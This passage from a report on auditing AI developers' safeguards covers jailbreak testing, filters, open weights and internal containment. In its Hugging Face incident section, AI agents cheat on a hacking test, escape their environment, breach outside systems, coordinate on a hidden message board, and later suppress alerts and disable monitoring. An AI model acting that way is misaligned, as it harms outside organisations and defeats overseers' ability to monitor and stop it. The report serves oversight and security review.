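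| **Benign** | Debugging, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a slightly successful jailbreak may reach only low-risk material. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it, so the user still gets some help.

Text filters can miss disguised requests, so Timm and colleagues recommend using several kinds of filter. A developer can also check the model's intermediate reasoning, which users don't normally see, and the internal numbers it computes. Either may reveal a dangerous answer before it appears as text. Filters should also check the whole conversation, since someone can spread a harmful request over many messages.

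A reviewer should also confirm that the filters cover every route to the model. A company may protect its own website but forget an older programming interface or a cloud partner's version of the service.

### Monitoring, bans and referral

Suppose someone asks forty questions over three months, each of them harmless, that together cover the steps of building a weapon. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would not catch this, so the company has to keep conversations and look for patterns across them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 and admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even then, a company that kept only the past 30 days of conversations would never have all forty questions at once.

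Anthropic later announced a system for business customers that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects reasonably well against a rogue employee at an honest company, but less well if the company is a front for the misuser, because Anthropic would then depend mainly on automated detection.

A banned user can open another account or go to a competitor. Referral to the authorities is the only measure that still applies to them when they do. The company needs written criteria for referrals, because it would report novelists and students to the police if the threshold were too low and could leave a serious plot unreported if it were too high. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. A reviewer can check a sample of past bans for how long each user stayed active after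 the first dangerous request, whether the company closed linked accounts, and whether anyone considered a referral.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, by removing relevant material before training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found cyber content and tasks on researching software flaws in two phases of training and removed them, but kept general programming material.

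The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the new Kimi model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still scored about nine-tenths as high as the unfiltered one and outperformed its predecessor.

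Hacking may be one of the hardest areas for this method because it draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The method could work better for narrow knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. A reviewer should ask for the same comparison of two versions, and also test the filtered model with web search on, because the model could look up what the developer removed.

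### Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

The simplest measure is the success rate of known jailbreaks, meaning the share of dangerous test requests that get a usable answer. Averaging this rate across jailbreaks is misleading. If 99 jailbreaks never work and one works on 90% of requests, the average is 0.9%, but an attacker who knows the one that works will usually succeed. The company should report the success rate of the most effective jailbreak for each danger.

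A company can block every known jailbreak and still be open to new ones, so reviewers also measure how much work an expert needs to find one. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Reviewers can learn little from such figures without knowing the testers' skill, tools and level of access. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also protects the company only until someone publishes the method, after which anyone can copy it.

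Because some jailbreaks matter much more than others, Anthropic has worked with industry partners to draft a scale that grades their severity from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Assessors can raise the grade but not lower it.

A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. The rule is sensible, but it gives the developer an incentive to overstate what existing tools can do, so someone outside the company should check the comparison.

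### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies in the same way during the summer of 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The researchers tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests in each area. If a combination worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak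 if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in an area, which is a narrower meaning of "universal" than Anthropic's.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | None found |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | None found |

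More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok 4.5. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. Even so, a difference this large means that someone stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's product.

Results of zero successes call for more caution, because even if none of 1,000 random attempts works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 300,000 combinations in a pool of 100 million would work. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but can be especially effective against well-protected models. They tested only plain conversations, not models acting as agents.

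Three automated graders scored the answers, and people checked a sample of 600. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true success counts are probably higher. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so the results measure how often safeguards fail, not how much an attacker would gain.

Progress varied by area even within one company. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. A single score for the whole model would not have shown this difference.

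FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard based on these techniques. A model's safeguards should be reasonable and up to date, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model could meet this standard and still be unsafe, but one that fails it lacks protections that other companies have already described publicly and put into use.

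A minimum standard like this is useful to a reviewer because failing it is hard to excuse. But developers can patch the listed techniques without becoming much safer against others. FAR.AI plans to revise the list, and a company could also reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret from the staff who build its safeguards.

### Time to detect and fix

New jailbreaks will keep appearing, so a reviewer should measure how long the company takes to learn of one, confirm it, and release a fix that works. One way is to have an outside tester use a new jailbreak without warning the monitoring team. After the fix, the tester should try close variations to check that it blocks more than the original wording.

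Preventing misuse depends heavily on whether outsiders can report the jailbreaks they find. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government intervened in June 2026. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company, but the channel offers no payment and did not initially cover CBRN jailbreaks.

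### Wrongful refusals

A company could stop nearly all misuse by refusing nearly everything, so a reviewer also has to measure how often safeguards block legitimate work. Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, the filter would block 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones.

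Anthropic accepted a high rate of wrongful refusals in biology when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. An August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Students and doctors benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for research.

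Overall rates don't show how often safeguards affect people in particular fields. At launch, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a virologist might have triggered them in nearly every session. The fair test is to give the model real tasks from working biologists and security researchers and count how many it completes. The company should also track how long these users wait for vetted access, since a refusal disrupts their work much less if they can get approval within a week.

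### The export controls of June 2026

A dispute over Fable 5 shows how much can depend on judging one jailbreak correctly. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

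On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

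Both sides accepted that a bypass existed but disagreed about how serious it was. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites press reports that the bypass gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that the model had also written code to exploit one flaw, but said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

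The government published little to support its view, and its letter to Anthropic did not explain the concern in detail. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for others to check.

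The department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Public access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce. By the time access returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also said researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The new classifier blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one. Fable 5.1, released later, partly reversed this, and users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards.

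Mondaq describes the government's legal position as new in treating an AI model itself as a controlled item and access to it as an export. A developer can't assume that officials will use these powers only for severe jailbreaks. It should be able to show within hours whether a reported bypass gives an attacker anything that other models don't. Being able to restrict one group of users without shutting out the rest also helps. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would help a company comply with a similar order, but nationality is poor evidence of whether someone intends harm.

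### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards depend on the company running the model. Once it publishes the weights, they work only where whoever runs a copy chooses to keep them:

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| **Identity checks, vetted access and bans** | Anyone can run a copy without an account |
| **Filters** | Whoever runs the copy can leave them out |
| **Monitoring** | The developer can't see what happens on private machines |
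| **Trained refusal** | It works until someone retrains the model |
| **Removal of training data** | The gap remains, but further training may fill it |
| **Fixes and withdrawal** | The developer can improve new versions, but old copies stay in use |

AISI notes that developers lose these options permanently. A licence is a poor substitute because criminals would ignore it, and it may restrict only some uses. TechInformed reports that the licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, for example, requires some businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with the company, but this condition does not cover internal use.

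An open-weight developer can instead review what its model could do after someone removes its refusals. To do this, the developer retrains a copy to comply with harmful requests, tests its abilities, and records how much time and money the retraining took. OpenAI studied resistance to tampering before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological risks.

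The developer should then compare the retrained copy with models that are already public, and judge the difference against its threat profiles. Zhang argues that these profiles matter most for open-weight models because the developer can't correct a mistaken assumption about attackers after release. Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule is clear, but it allows the release of a model just below the frontier, which would still be a large step up for attackers who had only weaker public models.

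Publishing a model openly lets researchers study it directly and gives users a version that no company can alter or withdraw. Moonshot argues that open models also help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Zhang doubts that this outweighs the help to attackers, who need only one working flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. The balance may also differ between cyberattacks and biological threats, since defenders can often fix software within days, but a laboratory can't produce a new vaccine that quickly.

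Developers can leave time for outside tests by offering a model through their own service before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation of the model. The eleven days between these dates are enough for automated tests but too short for a serious uplift trial, so a developer that wants one has to give evaluators access earlier or publish the weights later.

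## Securing models that the company uses and tests internally

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, needs its own part of the review even if the company never releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how it differs from public release. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because these are more useful for research and the users are employees, not anonymous strangers. Internal models may also have permission to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right access can redirect a model, deliberately or by mistake, by rewriting its standing instructions.

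A company's internal model may also be its strongest. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### The Hugging Face incident

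In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which take long series of actions with software tools. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately.

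The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| **27 June** | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide that the evaluation need not stop |
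| **4–8 July** | Agent activity brings down a shared internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests |
| **8 July** | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| **9 July** | An agent takes over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| **10–12 July** | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and spread through its systems |
| **13–19 July** | Agents gain full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |
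| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| **19–21 July** | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; it links the activity to Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in June to let the evaluation continue. The people who led the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Rebuilding the service wiped the board as a side effect.

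The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first disclosure to add that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

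No human directed the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents already had the hidden answer but kept going, because published material about the test suggested that the answer alone would not earn a pass. OpenAI's version had no such rule, so continuing the intrusion could not have improved their scores. A reviewer should therefore examine the test as well as the environment it runs in, and check whether some tasks may be impossible, how long an agent can keep trying, and whether it can report failure and stop.

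### Safeguards that a capability test can keep

A capability test needs refusals switched off, but OpenAI also ran the evaluation without the monitors that read models' intermediate reasoning. It already used these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it learned from the incident. Even so, there was little reason to leave the monitors off, because watching for intrusions and alerting staff does not interfere with a test of hacking ability.

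OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Those instructions might also change the models' scores, but testers who leave them out need stronger isolation.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the measures that followed in August. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It tightened isolation, cut permanent access rights and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models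 it covered. OpenAI also began training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

The incident also raised doubts about when OpenAI's own limits should have applied. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the models might already have passed the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" at that threshold until it has specified strong enough controls. A developer that assesses a model only before release could fail to notice that the model has passed such a threshold.

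### Questions to ask about a test environment

The incident suggests five questions for a reviewer:

1. What can the test machines reach? The answer should include every supporting service they can contact, and everything those services can contact in turn.
2. Which credentials could an agent obtain? Passwords and keys stored on shared systems count, as do any that outsiders have left exposed online.
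3. Who can halt a run, and how quickly? The on-call engineer needs the authority to stop an expensive experiment without first winning an argument with its owner.
4. What does the company log, and who reads it? Staff need to connect events across separate runs, and the agent must not be able to change the record.
5. Could the test harm outsiders? The company needs a way to recognise attacks on other organisations, and a contact at each service its agents are likely to approach.

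Written answers are not enough to show that security controls work, so a tester can place a harmless program in the environment and have it try to reach an outside address, open a planted credential and send a message to a second run. The reviewer then records which attempts succeeded, which raised an alert and how long staff took to respond.

### Comparing OpenAI's containment measures

By November 2026, OpenAI had published enough about its new containment system to check it against these questions. Its policy is to train frontier models without a live internet connection. Restricted test environments, virtual machines and barriers around the whole computing cluster form successive layers of containment. Agents practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

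OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It had kept some limited connections for functions such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost all the services involved. They also escaped from virtual machines. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and told the suppliers. These tests are much better evidence than a network diagram, but they can't show that a stronger future model would also fail to break out. OpenAI should repeat them with each new model before giving it tools.

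OpenAI quickly detected an incident on 20 September but was slow to stop it. An agent in training, which should have been offline, reached an outside chatbot and sent it a trial question, then 18 requests for help. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The automatic stop did not work, and staff were confused about whether to intervene. They ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had given responders 30 minutes in the most severe cases to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

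In its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the company paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and retested the system. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

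In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this number with every request for output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. Once a person or monitor orders a stop, the software refuses all further requests from that job.

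The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which comes from temporary storage that helps the system handle many requests. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. It makes sense to put the stop in the software that runs the models, because researchers constantly change the code for individual experiments and could break a stop placed there.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. In September, if the alert had automatically triggered that decision, the output would have ended less than 16 minutes after the incident began. If staff had still taken two and a half hours to decide, the new system would have saved almost no time. A reviewer should therefore measure the whole period from the first forbidden action to the last output.

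Stopping a model's output also may not stop programs it has already started, particularly on someone else's computers. In July, an agent gained a foothold in the Modal customer's application, and agents could use that foothold for later attacks. A test of the stop mechanism should include a harmless program that keeps running after the model stops producing output, to see whether staff find it and shut it down.

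### Models that staff use at work

Isolation is less useful once employees use a model for everyday work. At OpenAI, such a model may have access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company then relies more on the model's training, limits on its actions and live monitoring. It says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

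In July 2026, before it redeployed an internal model, OpenAI tested a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the employee to review it. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be minor. Replaying past incidents is a useful way to check that a known problem won't recur, but it gives less information about new kinds of misbehaviour. The employee can also tell the model to continue, and may be in a hurry to finish the work. For serious alerts, someone outside the project should decide whether the model continues.

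Monitors also need protection from the models they watch. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps in coverage. That month OpenAI disclosed that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A reviewer can give a human tester an agent's account and ask them to try to turn off the monitor, delete a log entry and start a session without monitoring. All three attempts should fail and raise an alert through a separate system.

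### What the laws require for internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kodama and Chen explain that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper list the same quarterly duty under New York's RAISE Act. The framework duties in both laws also cover extensive internal use, as will those in Illinois's SB 315 from 2028. Signatories to the EU Code must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

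Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, identified three gaps in the California, New York and EU rules:

- **Unclear scope:** The state laws do not define "extensively", so a company can decide that a trial by 200 engineers does not count. In Europe, the line between exempt research and regulated use is unclear.
- **Assessments that go out of date:** Staff may retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems every week. The EU rules require a new assessment after a significant change, but the company judges what is significant.
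- **Little outside visibility:** Customers and independent researchers can't notice problems in a model they can't use. The states receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and have no independent way to verify them.

Legislators have since replaced New York's text, and audits in Illinois will partly address the lack of verification. The other two gaps still matter to a reviewer. A company can narrow them by defining extensive use as a number of users or a set of permissions, and by repeating the review whenever a model gains a new tool, new data or more access.

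The reporting duties also fit the July incident poorly. California developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. But most categories of reportable incident depend on death, injury or a catastrophe, and the July incident caused none of these. Another covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, though lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct was deceptive or merely unauthorised. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even when nobody is hurt.

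California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under more general laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Bonta's claims are still allegations, but the suit shows that a developer testing a dangerous model has to consider more than compliance with SB 53.

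### Does the EU's research exemption cover such tests?

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that tests like OpenAI's therefore fall outside the Act. The argument matters because the European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

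The exemption fits the unreleased research model fairly well, since OpenAI never intended to sell it and was measuring its abilities when the incident happened. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI had already released that model. The exemption also fits less well when employees use a model for ordinary work. Kwon and Casper point out that Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include a company's "own use", so a model that writes production code every day may be in service even if no customer sees it.

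OpenAI has also signed the Code, which requires signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. That supports applying the rules to internal tests, though a company could argue that a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts. Until a court or the Commission decides whether the rules apply, the requirements register should list the Code's measures for internal tests as duties and note the dispute. Relying on the exemption would avoid little work, since the company would still need the same controls to keep its agents out of other people's systems.

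## Comparing controls with risks and finding the gaps

Most of the tests so far examine one control at a time. Gap analysis compares the protection each risk requires with the protection the company can show is working. A gap may be a missing control, a control too weak for the attacker it faces, or a control nobody has tested. Untested controls are the easiest to overlook because lists of controls still show them as present.

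### Building the table

The gap table has a row for each threat profile and a column for each route to harm: theft of the weights, ordinary access, and a model inside the company. The reviewer works through each cell in the same order:

1. Describe how the harm in this profile could come about by this route. If the route doesn't apply, write down why, so that an empty cell always means unfinished work.
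2. State the protection needed.
3. List the controls in place.
4. Grade the evidence that they work.
5. Estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk left after those controls.
6. Propose a remedy, or give a reason for leaving things as they are.

Reviewers list the protection needed before the existing controls, because those who start with the controls tend to describe the company's current security and call it sufficient. Some routes are indirect. For example, an amateur could download weights that a criminal gang stole and published, so the theft cell in the amateur's row has to name protection that would stop the gang.

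The company's safety framework and its legal duties supply some of the entries for protection needed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, supplies others. Under the template, a company would need security at RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) before developing a model that could give non-experts expert-level guidance on chemical or biological weapons. Before releasing the model, it would need identity checks for advanced chemistry and biology, monitoring, filters, and thousands of hours of red-teaming that found no universal jailbreak.

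The template is only a starting point. METR (2025) says it does not believe its November update reduces risks to acceptable levels. The August draft also leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to get. A company that copied the template would therefore have no row for radiological weapons, the only type for which the model gave material uplift in the Amazon trial.

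A developer may also need stronger controls than the law requires. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that covers these risks, exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are public. A reviewer should still compare the two models on each risk.

Here is the amateur's row with invented entries. For readability, the three routes run across the top and the steps run down the side.

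| | Theft of the weights | Ordinary access | Model inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How it could happen** | The amateur downloads a copy that someone else stole | The amateur gets dangerous help from the public product | The amateur takes over an employee's account and uses a version that never refuses |
| **Protection needed** | Stop criminal gangs and insiders | No universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of expert attack | Only named staff can use that version, and someone reviews what they do |
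| **Controls in place** | Encryption, two-person approval | Trained refusal, output filter, account monitoring | A rule in the staff handbook |
| **Evidence** | Settings and logs | Separate tests of each layer | The written rule |
| **Residual risk** | About 2 successful misuses a year | Between 0.4 and 4 a year | Unknown |
| **Remedy** | Hire a team to attempt a theft | Test the layers together | Enforce the rule in software, then test it |

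The last column involves no arithmetic. A handbook rule can't stop an intruder with a stolen password, so the company can start fixing that gap at once.

### Grading the evidence

A simple scale keeps reviewers from treating a policy document and a failed break-in as equal proof:

| Grade | Evidence | Example for two-person approval |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Someone says the control exists | An engineer mentions it in a meeting |
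| **1** | A written policy requires it | The security manual forbids transfers with one approval |
| **2** | The reviewer has seen it installed | The storage system's settings require two approvals |
| **3** | Records show that it operates | Every transfer last quarter had two approvals |
| **4** | It blocks a direct test | A tester with one approval can't copy the file |
| **5** | It survives a realistic attack | A skilled team spends a month trying to get a dummy file by any means |

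Grades 4 and 5 differ because a direct test follows the route the control's designers expected, while a realistic attacker might ignore the approval system and look for a backup copy.

The grade should also come with a note on how thorough the check was. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for assessors of US government systems, divides their methods into examining, interviewing and testing. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive, both in how deeply the assessor looks and in how large a sample they take. Examining a policy may mean quickly checking for missing content or thoroughly analyzing whether it is correct and consistent. A direct test on one server is good evidence about that server, but it may reveal little about 500 others that different teams set up.

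A high grade applies only to the kind of attacker and the version of the system in the test. If a control survives a month of attacks by a small team, that is weak evidence that it would stop a foreign intelligence service. The reviewer should lower the grade when the model gains new abilities or engineers rebuild the system around it.

### What penetration tests, red-team exercises and drills add

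A penetration test looks for technical flaws, such as an unpatched server or a badly configured account. It is useful and fairly cheap, but often covers a single system in isolation. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets out how banks and other financial firms in Europe can test their defences, notes that such tests don't cover a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures.

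In a red-team exercise under the European Central Bank's method, specialists first collect intelligence about the attackers most likely to target the firm. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems. Only a small control group knows about the exercise, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. The firm doesn't pass or fail, because the purpose is to find strengths and weaknesses.

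Testing live systems can crash them or expose data, so an AI developer should give the testers a dummy file to steal. Cost also limits how often exercises can be run. The ECB treats one every three years as normal, but that is too long a gap for a developer whose models may gain dangerous abilities within months. A full exercise every year or two, with narrower attacks on each major new model, would be more realistic.

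In a drill, staff rehearse their response to a staged emergency, with or without a simulated attacker. Drills reveal problems with authority and communication. In OpenAI's September incident, staff were slow to end the run partly because they were unsure whether to intervene. An afternoon's drill might have revealed that confusion, which a penetration test would not have found.

### Estimating how often misuse would succeed

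For ordinary access, several safeguards stand between a request and a dangerous answer. The expected number of successful misuses per year is:

**attempts × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails, given that layer 1 failed × chance that layer 3 fails, given that both earlier layers failed**

An attempt here is one person's sustained effort, which may take months and many requests. It succeeds if the person gets the help they wanted, whether or not they cause harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

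The following numbers are invented. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon. The model's trained refusal fails in 10% of attempts, the output filter fails in 5%, and account monitoring fails to stop the person in time in 40%. If the three layers fail independently:

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.4 a year

That is one success every two and a half years. But the filter might do worse on the attempts that reach it, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool the filter. If the filter fails half the time once the refusal has failed:

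200 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 4 a year

The risk is ten times higher, even though each layer's own score is the same. At worst, the filter misses half of the attempts that get past the refusal, because those are 10% of all attempts and the filter misses only 5% of all attempts.

The individual scores also set an upper limit on the total. The three layers can't all fail together more often than the best one fails alone, so the total can't exceed 200 × 0.05 = 10 a year. If the individual scores are right, a reviewer can report that limit without knowing how the layers interact.

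Between these extremes, the chance that two layers both fail depends on the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. If the layers' failure rates are p and q and the correlation is r, the chance that both fail is:

**pq + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]**

In the example, a correlation of zero gives the original 0.4 successes a year. If monitoring still fails 40% of the time, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the total to about 1.4.

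### Do layers fail together in practice?

Using several layers of protection is standard advice. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces part of the reasoning to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer has holes but the other layers cover them. This works only if the holes are in different places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody states how much protection a layer adds, even though everyone recommends using them.

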